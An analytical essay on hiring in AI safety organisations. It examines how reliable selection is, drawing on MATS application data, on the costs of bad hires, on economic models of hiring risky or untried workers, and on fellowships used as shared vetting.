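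In the discussion of *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, the participant who doubted the leaders' valuations asked whether an employer would choose the same person again if it gave the same applicants different work test questions. They compared hiring with the SAT, the American university admission test, which has many questions and has been refined over decades.

Each section of the SAT is scored from 200 to 800. As of 2010, the standard error of the difference between two students' scores was about 40 to 45 points, so the test would rank two students whose true abilities differ by 20 points in the wrong order about a third of the time. The participant concluded that one sitting probably would not identify the best reader in a fairly large group of good students.

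Employers have an advantage over the people who write the SAT because they can choose tasks that resemble the job. But they use far fewer questions, mark many answers by judgement and reject most applicants after seeing only a few of their answers. The participant argued that if five runs of a hiring process might produce three or four different winners, the winner of any one run is unlikely to be much better than the second or even the fifth candidate.

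If an employer ran the same hiring process twice, the top applicant might change. How often this would happen depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores, which no AI safety employer seems to have published. If the correlation were 0.6, the top applicant out of 100 would come top again only about 15% of the time. Narrowly missing out on a job is therefore weak evidence that an applicant is worse than the person hired.

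However, two employers can disagree about an applicant and both be right if they want different skills. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, an unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS applications, reports that mentors in interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while mentors who worked on controlling and overseeing AI systems preferred software engineering and soft skills.

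### What the MATS scores predicted

The MATS analysis has by far the most figures on how well selection works in AI safety. Its author had access to applicants' test scores and mentors' evaluations, so they probably worked for or with MATS.

*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, another page of the analysis, refers to CLAUDE.md, a file programmers use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. An AI system may therefore have done part of the work, which might explain why the text sometimes contradicts the tables.

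For summer 2026, a language model graded applicants in empirical research, the largest group. Research skills made up half of the overall score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The analysis mostly measures a score's accuracy as the chance that an applicant the mentors chose had a higher score than one they did not choose, so 50% is no better than a coin toss.

| Score | What it was meant to predict | People | Result |
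|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Which applicants mentors ranked, among all in empirical research | 1,683 | 82% |
| Overall score | Which applicants mentors ranked, among those who reached them | 791 | 68% |
| Test of research judgement | Which applicants mentors ranked, among those who took it | 393 | 63% |
| Coding test | Who was good enough for admission, in three earlier cohorts | 499 to 924 per cohort | 70% to 78% |
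| Coding test | Mentors' evaluations of fellows, in the same cohorts | 57 to 71 per cohort | Correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 |
| Overall score | Result of a separate five-hour work test | 87 | Correlation of 0.05 |

The 82% is partly circular because MATS used the score to decide who could apply to mentors, so most low scorers could not appear on a mentor's list. The 68% is a fairer figure. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations on the test of research judgement, compared with 12% of those who fell below expectations.

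All these figures show how well a score predicts the mentors' choices, but the mentors may choose badly. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that people who did well on a standard coding test were more likely to be admitted, but that mentors did not rate them more highly during the fellowship. The author recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

The recommendation may be right, but the correlations do not prove that the test is useless to MATS for choosing among all applicants. They cover only people who got in, so range restriction will have reduced them. Applicants with poor coding scores also needed other strengths to get in, such as an excellent research record, and those strengths probably helped them during the fellowship. This could hide a real advantage from coding skill, or even make good coders look worse than average.

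The separate work test has the same limitation. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes a five-hour engineering exercise for people who wanted to work with mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI. All 87 had already passed several stages, and the correlation between their overall scores and their test scores plausibly lies between −0.17 and 0.26. The overall score may be a poor guide to engineering skill, or it may have already screened out the weak engineers.

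Another page, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, tests how well the application as a whole predicted mentors' evaluations, using coding scores, education, background and, for the later cohorts, reviewers' ratings. Together these accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three cohorts' evaluations, although the figure given in the text is less than 25%.

Those percentages overstate how accurate the predictions were, because with only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort, even measures unrelated to performance will seem to explain some of the variation by chance. The analysis seems to have used nine measures in the two later cohorts, and nine useless ones would explain 14% to 17% of the variation on average. After the usual adjustment for this, the results correspond to correlations of about zero, 0.5 and 0.3. The range is wide but not far from the validities that Sackett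 and colleagues found for ordinary jobs.

Mentors' evaluations are an imperfect measure of performance too. Mentors rated skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment separately, but *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that one overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings. The mentors had also chosen many of the fellows they were rating, and may have wanted to think they had chosen well.

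*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average evaluations between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts, even though MATS added a central review of applications for the last one. The author suspects that the quality of the applicants limits the scores. Mentors may instead be judging fellows against others in the same cohort, in which case the average would hardly change even if selection improved.

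Publications are a less personal measure. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds that in the two most recent MATS cohorts, fellows' earlier publication records were the strongest predictor of whether they published after the program. But the comparison included only 21 fellows from one cohort and 87 from the other, and people who had already published papers would probably have published more than the other fellows even without MATS.

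Applicant measures can predict performance poorly in other fields too. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied people in America training to be both doctors and researchers. None of the applicant measures they examined predicted performance in training or later research effort, even when they compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. They too could follow only people who had been good enough to get in.

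### The applicants nobody observes

The best way to test a selection cutoff is to admit some people below it and see how they do. MATS did something close to this for summer 2026, when it made exceptions to its usual selection by overall score. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows three groups.

| Why MATS made an exception | People | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score in the top 10% | 14 | 5 (36%) |
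| Trainee of Neel Nanda, a mentor with his own selection process | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| A language model recommended them for a mentor other than Nanda | 118 | 13 (11%) |

Mentors ranked 19% of all the empirical-research applicants who reached them. The coders did better than that average, but 14 people are too few to be sure. Nanda's trainees had low overall scores, but many of their rankings probably came from his own process. The third group did worse than average, though 13 of its members impressed a mentor.

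MATS rejected another 892 applicants in empirical research at that stage, and mentors never properly considered them. They were probably weaker than the people who got exceptions, since those people had been singled out. But if mentors would have ranked even 3% of the 892, the automated scoring made MATS miss about 27 people whom mentors would have wanted.

The table in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows that mentors ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth of the applicants who reached them, and 7%, 30% and 2% of the next three tenths. This does not support the analysis's claim that applicants with low scores had almost no chance with mentors, which is part of its case for a stricter cut-off in the next round. A cut-off at the 40th percentile, the top of the suggested range, would have removed about 33 of the 130 ranked applicants in the table. Some of these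 may have come through the exceptions, but the loss would still be large.

Even these figures show only whom mentors chose, because the cohort had not finished when the author wrote the analysis. MATS could now compare the performance of the fellows it admitted as exceptions with that of the others. Other attempts to test hiring in the movement also lack data on later performance. *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's Full-Stack Engineer* modelled which of 85 applicants to the Centre for Effective Altruism passed each stage, so it describes what impressed the employer rather than who would have been good at the job.

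After its 2018 hiring round, Open Philanthropy offered to connect some of the strongest applicants it had rejected with other employers. Their later careers would be some evidence of how many good analysts it missed, but nobody seems to have published what became of them.

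## What a bad hire costs and how small organisations respond

Employers often misjudge applicants, so some of the people they hire will do badly. How much of this risk an employer should accept depends on how much harm a bad hire would do. In a team of five to thirty people, that harm can be far greater than a wasted salary.

### What a failed hire can cost

The predictable costs are the person's pay, any severance, their manager's time and another search. Suppose someone on $120,000 a year proves unsuitable and leaves after six months with three months' severance. Their pay and severance come to $90,000. A manager who spent five hours a week on them has lost 130 hours, or $13,000 at $100 an hour. If a new search costs $20,000, the total is $123,000.

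A participant in the discussion of *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* guessed that even a slightly sub-optimal hire might take up more than 60 hours of staff time a year, with a small chance of something much worse. Sixty hours is only a week and a half of one person's work, so the case for caution depends mostly on that small chance.

Some of these costs can arise in any small organisation. 80,000 Hours (2018), in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, warns that one disgruntled employee can demoralise a team and temporarily undo the work of several good hires. All the organisations it surveyed had fewer than 30 staff. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* points out that a large company or a local council can cope with one mediocre employee, while a start-up might fail because of one.

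Other risks are greater in AI safety than in most fields. Someone who tests unreleased AI models could leak confidential information, and the developer might then stop giving the organisation access. A policy adviser who misleads an official could lose the trust that colleagues had spent years building. A careless researcher could report that a safety technique works when it doesn't, and other teams might waste months on it or, worse, rely on it. A funder who heard about any of this might hesitate over the next grant. These harms are plausible, but no AI safety employer seems to have published data on how often they happen or how much damage they do.

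### Harm to colleagues

The best-known measurements come from ordinary businesses. Michael Housman and Dylan Minor studied nearly 60,000 workers at 11 companies, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Beware of those toxic co-workers* (2015). They counted a worker as toxic if the employer had fired them for serious misconduct, such as theft, fraud, bullying or sexual harassment. Avoiding one toxic worker saved a company an estimated $12,489, while a worker in the top 1% saved it $5,303 through extra output.

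The $12,489 is the cost of replacing good workers who quit because of a toxic colleague, according to Quartz's *Turns out toxic coworkers are more expensive than superstar hires*. It excludes lawsuits, fines and the lower productivity of those who stay. Minor also found that people who worked alongside a toxic colleague were more likely to be dismissed themselves.

These amounts are a poor guide to AI safety because, according to the trade site HR Dive, the workers all had hourly, front-line service jobs. A company can probably replace such workers much faster than a research organisation can replace a senior scientist. The study also covers only misconduct, whereas most failed hires in a research team probably work too slowly or need too much help, and they are less likely to drive colleagues away.

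Toxic workers tended to be very productive, which made managers reluctant to get rid of them. AI safety employers rely heavily on work tests, and a productive bully could get the top score on every one. More work tests would do little to prevent this kind of mistake, though talking to former colleagues might. Minor found three warning signs in how people described themselves: little concern for others, overconfidence, and insisting that one should always follow the rules. The third is a warning sign because people who said they never broke rules were more likely to be fired for breaking them.

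### How sure an employer has to be

Let B be what a good hire would add over their whole stay, after subtracting their pay and other costs, and let C be what a bad hire would cost. If p is the chance that a candidate would be a good hire, hiring them is better than leaving the post empty when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged,

p > C / (B + C)

If a bad hire costs as much as a good one adds, the employer should hire anyone who is more likely than not to succeed. If a bad hire costs three times what a good one adds, the chance of success must be above 75%.

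The table assumes that a good hire adds $200,000 a year for three years, so B is $600,000. It also assumes that a colleague who quits is worth the same amount.

| What a failed hire costs | C | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, severance, management and a new search | $123,000 | 17% |
| The same, plus a 1 in 4 chance that a good colleague quits | $273,000 | 31% |
| The same, but a good colleague certainly quits | $723,000 | 55% |
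| Three times what a good hire adds | $1,800,000 | 75% |

On these figures, if only the predictable costs counted, it would be worth hiring someone with a one in five chance of success. An employer that insists on a 75% chance must think that a typical failure costs as much as losing nearly three good colleagues, or that good hires add much less than $200,000 a year. That threshold may be right for someone who will handle confidential information about unreleased models, but it is harder to justify for someone who will organise events.

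The formula compares hiring a candidate with leaving the post empty, but an employer may expect someone better to apply soon. If continuing the search is worth V, the candidate's chance of success must exceed (C + V) / (B + C). If we count only the predictable costs, a V of $100,000 raises the threshold from 17% to 31%.

### How a second test can fill a post

An employer that must be very sure of an applicant before hiring can leave a post empty even when plenty of applicants would succeed. Suppose 500 people apply, 50 of them would do well, and a bad hire does three times as much harm as a good hire does good. The employer then needs to be at least 75% sure that an applicant would do well. If its test passes 80% of the good applicants and 10% of the rest, 40 good applicants and 45 bad ones remain. Each has a 47% chance of being good, which is below 75%, so the employer should hire none of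 them.

Suppose the employer gives those 85 people another test, equally accurate, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. Of the 40 good applicants, 32 pass, along with four or five of the 45 bad ones. Anyone who passes both tests has about an 88% chance of being good, which is high enough for the employer to hire. The employer has rejected 18 good people over the two tests, but it loses little if it has only one post to fill, since it still has 32 good people to choose from.

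Good applicants are scarcer for senior posts. If only five of the 500 would do well, a much larger share of those who pass will have passed by luck.

| Good applicants among 500 | Chance of being good after one test | After two tests | After three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47% | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 7% | 39% | 84% |

A cautious employer would then need three tests, which may partly explain why some small organisations put people through so many stages. But three tests reject about half of the good applicants, and an employer with only five can't easily spare them.

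Real tests also tend to have overlapping errors. For example, two written exercises may both favour fluent writers. If the second test passed 90% of the remaining good applicants but also half of the bad ones, 36 good applicants and 22 or 23 bad ones would remain from the original 500. A hire from this group would have only a 62% chance of success, and the post would stay empty. A different kind of evidence, such as a reference or a trial, would help more than a third written exercise.

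### Mistakes that nobody sees

When a hire goes wrong, colleagues notice the missed deadlines within months and remember who made the decision. But an employer rarely finds out that it rejected someone who would have done well, because that person goes elsewhere. Managers' experience therefore tends to make them more cautious over time, even if they were already cautious enough.

Managers may also be cautious for personal reasons. *Sorting & Investing in Employees*, a textbook on the economics of employment, notes that managers often reject the argument for hiring risky candidates, perhaps because they expect criticism or a poor evaluation if the person fails. Suppose a good hire would add $200,000 and a bad one would cost $200,000, so the organisation should hire anyone with a better than even chance of succeeding. A manager who gets three times as much blame for a failure as credit for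 a success will want to be 75% sure, and will reject a candidate with a 70% chance, although hiring that person would gain the organisation $80,000 on average. The textbook suggests that employers avoid punishing managers for hiring mistakes, or let less cautious people do the hiring.

At least one leader in the field has said she was too cautious about hiring. In 2022 Claire Zabel led a team at Open Philanthropy that funded efforts to bring more people into work on long-term risks, including those from AI. In *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, she says she should have hired more people, and sooner. She thought she should have accepted slightly less confidence that each would suit the work and been more willing to part ways if they didn't. She partly blamed worries about her reputation and her limited tolerance for emotional pain, for instance when a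 risky hire might end with both sides unhappy.

Zabel's advice to hire faster was not meant for everyone. When a reader asked how other organisations could tell whether they were too cautious, she said that her team had been much more cautious than most in the movement, and that she still often advised inexperienced leaders to take more care. New founders, she said, tended to give a new employee a difficult question without any real plan to train them or any sign that they were unusually good at such work.

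A recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism suspected that many organisations in the movement reject a harmful number of good people. The recruiter argues in *Hiring* that these employers choose from a tiny pool if they give even slight preference to people who share the movement's outlook or know it well. Many of these employers also believe that the best candidate would achieve far more than the median one. If both are true, they lose a great deal by mistakenly rejecting the best candidate, whereas a bank that made the same mistake would have many more people to choose from.

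An employer that considers only its own interests could be more or less cautious about hiring than its mission warrants, because it ignores the effects on the rest of the field. The field loses little if another AI safety organisation hires the people it rejects. But if they go back to their old careers, the field loses all the AI safety work they would have done, while the employer is unaffected. Bad hires can also harm other organisations. For example, a leak by one could make AI companies reluctant to work with any outside researchers.

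### The case for risky candidates

*Hiring Risky Workers*, by the economist Edward Lazear (1998), makes the best-known argument for taking more chances. If two candidates have the same expected output, an employer that can dismiss people should often prefer the less predictable one, because it can keep that person if they do well and let them go if they don't. Lazear compares this to a financial option, whose owner profits if the price rises and can walk away if it falls.

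*Sorting & Investing in Employees* illustrates the argument with an investment bank choosing between two people, each on a salary of £100,000. One would certainly produce £200,000 a year. The other has an even chance of being a star who produces £500,000 a year or a failure who loses the bank £100,000 a year. Both would produce £200,000 a year on average.

The safe candidate earns the bank £100,000 a year after salary, or £1 million over ten years. A star would earn it £4 million. The bank would dismiss a failure after a year, having lost £200,000 including salary. The risky candidate is therefore worth, on average,

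½ × £4,000,000 − ½ × £200,000 = £1,900,000

which is almost twice as much as the safe candidate.

*The Upside Potential of Hiring Risky Workers* (Bollinger and Hotchkiss, 2003) found some evidence in baseball for Lazear's prediction that employers pay a premium for people whose performance is uncertain. It analysed the salaries and performance of major-league players other than pitchers from 1987 to 1993. But baseball teams had two advantages that AI safety organisations lack. They had unusually strong control over a new player, who could not negotiate his salary for three years or offer himself to every team for six, and they watched most players in the minor leagues first.

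Orszag and Zoega reach the opposite conclusion in *Hiring Risk and Labour Market Equilibrium*, which models each hire as an investment with an uncertain return. In the model, employers hire fewer people when they are less sure of workers' abilities, and young people suffer most because their performance is harder to predict. This looks closer to what junior applicants to AI safety jobs experience, though the model wasn't designed for such a small field.

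### Which of Lazear's conditions fail

Lazear's argument depends on the employer being able to spot a failure quickly, dismiss the person cheaply, limit the damage in the meantime and keep the stars. The next table changes the bank's figures to show how much each condition matters. It leaves out the value of any replacement.

| Situation | Star | Failure | Risky candidate on average | Safe candidate |
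|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | £4m | −£0.2m | £1.9m | £1m |
| Dismissing a failure takes three years | £4m | −£0.6m | £1.7m | £1m |
| A failure does another £2.5m of damage | £4m | −£2.7m | £0.65m | £1m |
| A star leaves after two years | £0.8m | −£0.2m | £0.3m | £1m |
| Either candidate would stay only two years | £0.8m | −£0.2m | £0.3m | £0.2m |
| Either would stay two years, and a failure does another £250,000 of damage | £0.8m | −£0.45m | £0.175m | £0.2m |

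**Slow dismissal** would still leave the risky candidate worth far more on average, even if the bank took three years to dismiss a failure. Employers may nevertheless react strongly to slow dismissal. In an EA Forum discussion, one manager described hiring someone with a history of disruptive arguments who became one of the organisation's best employees. The manager would not have taken the chance if the organisation had been unable to dismiss people after two or three months. The manager knew of another organisation where a bad hire had stayed for years, and thought that many leaders dismiss people too rarely because it is the most unpleasant part of the job.

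A bad hire is harder to spot when managers have little time to supervise. Open Philanthropy needed about two months of full-time trials to judge its research analysts. Some organisations told MATS Research in interviews that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to show whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision. A manager with hardly any time for a new employee would presumably need even longer, and could mistake the effects of neglect for a lack of talent.

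The damage a bad hire does before being dismissed can make the safe candidate the better choice, especially when a job is short. If the bank's employees would stay for ten years, a bad hire would have to do more than £1.8 million of extra damage for this to happen, but if they would stay for only two years, £200,000 would be enough. An organisation that expects the most important work on AI risk to happen soon therefore has less to gain from finding a star and can tolerate less damage from a bad hire.

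**Stars who leave** take most of the benefit with them. *Hiring Risky Workers* points out that uncertainty about a person's general ability is worth nothing to their first employer if other employers can see how good they are and hire them away. To benefit, the first employer needs private information about them or some obstacle to their leaving, and part of the uncertainty must be about how well they suit that employer. AI safety researchers often publish their work, so rivals can see who is good, and AI companies can offer more money. A star who moves to another safety team still helps to reduce the risks from AI, but the employer that took the chance on them has to find a replacement.

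Zabel told the same reader that bolder hiring makes more sense when the work is well defined, easy to teach and quick to check, and ideally when people can train for it elsewhere. It also helps if the manager is experienced, good at the work and emotionally ready to dismiss someone, if local law and custom make dismissal fairly easy, and if the team could survive a few difficult months without lasting harm. A bookkeeping job at an established organisation might meet all of these conditions, while an open-ended research job under a first-time founder would meet very few.

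### Accepting some failures

80,000 Hours followed Y Combinator's advice to hire slowly, but also wrote that even in well-run projects a substantial fraction of new hires don't stay long and cost more than they contribute. If so, an occasional bad hire doesn't show that a manager chose carelessly. A commenter who had worked in heavily regulated financial and professional services said, in response to the interviews with experienced professionals, that employers there largely treat bad hires as a cost of doing business and worry more about leaving a post empty. Those employers are usually much bigger than an AI safety team, so they can absorb a bad hire more easily.

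Seven interviewees who were trying to enter AI safety described its hiring as conservative, and some said that employers had openly preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk a wrong hire. They found this odd in a field that takes large risks with its grants. But a grant can end, while an employee who is doing badly takes up colleagues' time every day.

For senior posts, employers can often reduce the risk by checking a candidate's record. The matchmaker who worked on operations searches accepted that a bad senior hire can cost more than a bad junior one, but argued that an employer can learn far more from a senior person's past work. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* says that recruiters of senior legal executives can ask people they trust about a candidate because the pool is small. An AI safety organisation may not know anyone who has worked with a particular hospital administrator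 or civil servant, but it can call the candidate's former managers. They could describe years of real work, though they might not be able to tell how the person would fit into a very different culture.

### Probation and fixed-term contracts

Employers can also reduce the cost of a bad hire. A six-month contract, or a probation period with short notice, lets them end the arrangement with less expense and less ill feeling. Suppose that in the example with 500 applicants, a good hire would add $200,000 and a bad one would cost $600,000. If a six-month contract cut that cost to $100,000, the employer would need only a 33% chance of success to justify hiring, and could hire someone after a single test, when the chance is 47%.

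| Tests | Type of contract | Chance of success | Average gain from hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Permanent | 47% | −$224,000 |
| One | Six months at first | 47% | $41,000 |
| Two | Permanent | 88% | $101,000 |
| Two | Six months at first | 88% | $163,000 |

The second test adds more than the short contract does once the employer has decided to hire, so a short contract is a poor substitute for a good test that is easy to run. A short contract is most useful when further tests would reveal little new. The table also assumes that the same people would accept either contract. Someone with a secure job and a family may refuse six months' work, so the employer could lose its best candidates by offering it.

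A short contract doesn't prevent a leak or a serious error in the first few weeks. An employer can limit this risk by keeping new staff away from confidential material and high-stakes decisions at first. 80,000 Hours observed that many projects do this until people have had substantial training. But the employer then learns less about how new staff would handle the most sensitive parts of the job.

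Some organisations suggested four-week work trials to MATS Research. These trials would let them assess four or five times as many people, though less research would get done. Four weeks may be too short for jobs like Open Philanthropy's analyst posts, but could be enough for work with clear results, such as software engineering, where a manager can check within days whether something works.

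## Who pays to try out unproven people

An employer who tries out a newcomer must pay and supervise them for months. If the newcomer turns out to be very good, other employers soon hear about it and can offer them a job without having paid for the trial. Every employer would therefore rather someone else ran the trial, so the field tries out too few people.

### Terviö's model

Terviö's *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2009) models how this affects a whole occupation. In the model, talent is specific to the industry, and nobody knows how talented a person is until they do the job, which reveals it to everyone. Newcomers can't make a binding commitment to stay for years at a fixed wage, and they can't afford to pay an employer for the chance to prove themselves.

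Suppose, for illustration, that a newcomer's work could be worth between $0 and $200,000 a year, with every value equally likely, so the average is $100,000. A year in the job reveals the true figure, and the person can then work for eight more years.

At equal pay, an employer prefers anyone it knows to be worth more than $100,000 to an untried newcomer, so employers compete for these people and bid up their pay. Someone worth $180,000 can get up to $80,000 a year more than a newcomer. At that salary, they are no better a deal than a newcomer, even for the employer that took the risk of trying them out, so the reward for that risk goes to the employee.

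Someone worth $110,000 also stays in work, because they are better than the average newcomer, but this lowers the occupation's average output. A newcomer would produce $10,000 less that year on average, but might turn out to be worth $190,000 a year for the next eight years, and the employer could replace one who did badly. On these figures, average output is highest when people keep their jobs only if they are worth at least $150,000.

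| | Each employer hires whoever suits it best now | Average output is as high as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value at which a proven person stays in work | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Share of jobs held by newcomers | 1 in 5 | 1 in 3 |
| Average yearly output per job | $140,000 | $150,000 |

Newcomers would pay for more trials. When employers keep everyone worth over $100,000, a trial raises a newcomer's total pay over the following eight years by an average of $200,000. If newcomers could pay employers some of that in advance, employers would try out more of them. But few newcomers have the savings, and one who promised to stay at low pay in exchange for a trial could still leave.

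An occupation like this has a permanent shortage of proven people and a queue of untried ones. Marginal Revolution's *Why is there a shortage of talent in IT sectors* (2012) proposed this model when economists were asking why technology firms complained of a shortage but did not train more workers.

The model has had at least one serious test, in Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2017), *The inefficient advantage of experience in the market for football managers*. The published version, *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (2022), uses four decades of match results. More than a fifth of the experienced managers whom clubs hired had shown less ability than the average recent novice. Around 40% fell short of the level that would maximise average ability in the long run. Replacing all of these managers with novices would have raised average ability by only 0.1 standard deviations,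 so the waste was small. The model doesn't explain why clubs hired people worse than the average novice. They may have overrated experience, or valued something that match results don't show.

### How well the model fits AI safety

AI safety employers struggle to judge talent before a person starts work, as Open Philanthropy did with its research analysts. Once the person is working, other employers can judge a researcher by their public papers, but few outsiders know whether an operations manager runs payroll well. An employer that discovers an excellent operations manager therefore has a better chance of keeping them, so the model explains the reluctance to try novice researchers better than the reluctance to try novice generalists.

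The biggest difference is that many AI safety employers want the whole field to succeed. Suppose a non-profit in the invented example must choose between a proven person whose work is worth $120,000 a year and a newcomer. If it hires the newcomer, it loses $20,000 worth of work on average, but the trial leads to an average of $200,000 worth of better work over the next eight years, wherever the person does it. A non-profit that cared even a tenth as much about other organisations' work as about its own should be willing to hire the newcomer. But a manager with a deadline and a funder to satisfy may not think this way.

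The field loses that benefit if the newcomer leaves to make AI systems more powerful, and companies can easily outbid non-profits, even for beginners. Anthropic's fellowship offers $3,850 a week (Built In, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*), while MATS offers $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,250 a week, plus housing, meals and travel.

Some newcomers pay part of the cost of a trial by accepting less than they could earn elsewhere. In winter 2023–24, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour on the advice of its alumni. But Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) found in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* that few novice freelancers lower their rates to win a first job, because they expect employers to take a low price as a sign of poor work and are unsure of their own ability. AI safety applicants may have the same worries about offering to work for free.

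### Pallais's experiment

In 2010, the economist Amanda Pallais ran an experiment to find out whether employers try too few newcomers (*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, 2014). She advertised ten-hour jobs copying census records into a spreadsheet on oDesk, a website where employers hired freelancers to work remotely. She hired 952 people at random from the 3,767 who applied at $3 an hour or less. About three-quarters of those she hired had never had a job on the site.

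Pallais gave each person who did the work a public rating from one to five, based on their speed, accuracy, punctuality and ability to follow instructions. Half of the 952 could get only a brief comment that they were a pleasure to work with. Those in the other half who scored at least four got a detailed comment on whether they had met the deadline and followed the instructions, and roughly where they ranked for speed and accuracy, from the top 10% to the bottom 10%.

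She then followed everyone's work on the site for two months, leaving out the jobs she had given them.

| Group | Found work | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Novices she did not hire | 12% | $10 |
| Novices she hired, brief comment | 30% | $27 |
| Experienced workers she did not hire | 55% | $121 |
| Experienced workers she hired, brief comment | 53% | $101 |
| Experienced workers she hired, detailed comment | 69% | $187 |

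A single short job nearly tripled novices' earnings. Experienced workers gained nothing from one more rating with a brief comment, but a detailed comment helped them a good deal. For novices, the detailed comment added little to the effect of the rating. A detailed comment revealing that a worker had missed the deadline lowered that worker's earnings by $35 over the two months.

The novices learned almost nothing in ten hours of copying, so better skills can't explain the gain. Employers didn't treat the hire itself as a recommendation either. During the work, they could see that Pallais had hired the novices but not how she rated them, and they were no more likely to hire them than anyone else. They became more likely to hire the novices in the week after the ratings appeared.

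The people Pallais hired seem to have taken little work from others. She compared types of work that the experiment had affected more and less, and estimated that total employment rose by 950 hours a week, almost as much as the 1,010 extra hours her hires worked. Even on cautious assumptions, the gains to workers and employers outweighed the cost of the experiment, although the data entry was useless. The employment estimate is less secure than her other results because she did not choose at random which types of work to affect.

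The finding most likely to apply to AI safety is that one credible report on a beginner's work can help both the beginner and later employers a lot. The effect won't be the same size in AI safety. Pallais spent an average of $16.64 on each person and could measure their work objectively, whereas a fellowship place costs tens of thousands of dollars and nobody can measure a research agenda as objectively. Pallais thought the results were most relevant to ordinary low-wage jobs.

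Employers on oDesk also created new jobs when they could identify more good workers. An AI safety organisation with one vacancy and no spare manager can't create more jobs. Better information would help it choose the right applicant, but the others would still be out of work.

### Fellowships as shared vetting

Philanthropic funders who care about the whole field use fellowships to pay for the trials that individual employers won't. MATS Research says it could not run its upcoming programmes without Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Each MATS fellow gets a stipend, living costs, help from a research manager and $12,000 for computing. Employers contribute staff time by letting their researchers act as mentors, but an organisation that later hires a fellow pays nothing for what the mentor learned about them.

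Over 12 weeks, a mentor sees how a fellow chooses questions, how fast they get experiments working, and how they respond when a result is wrong. About three-quarters of fellows then continue for another six to twelve months. When a fellow applies for a job, the employer can ask the mentor about them. The hiring managers MATS Research interviewed relied more on these references than on job interviews, credentials or even publications, as long as they knew the mentor's standards. They found academic references of little use because professors routinely call their students brilliant.

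A fellowship's funder pays for some training as well as vetting. In a 2025 survey reported in the unsigned analysis of MATS applications, 32 alumni said that better research or technical skills had helped them, while 21 said that a reference from their mentor had.

Anthropic pays for its own trials. Its fellows are not employees, according to the announcement that launched the programme, but they work full-time with its researchers. Anthropic reports that more than 35% of past fellows have since joined the company full-time to work on safety, and that many others do safety work elsewhere. At $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, a fellow costs roughly $125,000. If 35% join, each hire costs about $360,000 before counting mentors' time, though the company also gets four months of research from each fellow. A company that pays well enough to keep the people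 it wants can justify that expense much more easily than a non-profit that expects to lose them.

### What alumni figures prove

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that about 80% of MATS alumni who took part before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that Clay's review of nine fellowships, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, found a similar figure. Clay calls his findings more directional than conclusive. Around 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded organisations in the field.

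These figures show that employers want people who have been through the best-known fellowships, but not how many of those people got jobs because of the fellowships. The programmes choose people who are already able and committed, many of whom would have entered the field anyway. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might otherwise have been doing that season, allowing more than one answer, 24% chose independent research on AI alignment without a mentor and 21% chose a job at a technology company that did not work on alignment.

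Alumni surveys add a further bias because people with good news are more likely to reply. In the 2025 MATS survey, between 83% and 100% of respondents from each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, above the programme's own figure of 80%. Some alumni say the programme gave them more than a reference. The head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, says on the MATS application page that his organisation almost certainly would not exist without MATS. If he is right, the fellowship created jobs as well as helping people compete for them.

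A fellowship could measure its effect by selecting people at random, as Pallais did. Suppose it has 30 places left and 60 applicants it can't rank. It could draw lots, then check two years later how many people in each group work in the field. If 80% of the winners and 60% of the losers did, the fellowship would have made the difference for about one in five winners. With groups this small, the gap could easily be due to chance, so the fellowship would need to repeat the draw over several cohorts. The losers would be no worse off than if the fellowship had chosen arbitrarily.

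### Standard evaluations

Hiring managers suggested to MATS Research that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste (the ability to pick promising questions), speed, communication and independence. Employers who had never met the mentor could then use the evaluation.

It is hard to keep evaluations honest once jobs depend on them. On oDesk, 64% of low-wage data-entry workers had a rating of exactly five out of five before Pallais began her experiment. Mentors usually like their fellows and want them to do well, so they could also score them too generously. Pallais avoided this in her detailed comments by ranking workers against one another. But MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows, so most mentors have only one or two people to compare. They would need several cohorts, or examples of what each score means, before a seven from one mentor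 meant the same as a seven from another.

Fellows might also want to keep a bad evaluation private. If programs allow this, employers will assume the worst about anyone who doesn't share an evaluation. If they don't, one poor match with a mentor could hurt a fellow's job prospects for years. A phone call between a mentor and an employer who trust each other avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't help a fellow whose mentor has few contacts.

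*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests an easier way to reuse information, by letting people who narrowly miss a place at one fellowship go straight to interviews at another. This would spare reviewers some work even if mentors' evaluations stayed as they are.

### Four weeks or three months

Some organisations suggested four-week trials to MATS Research, meant to screen four to five times as many people as a 12-week fellowship does. The shorter length alone would only triple the number screened, so the rest of the increase would have to come from spending less per person each week.

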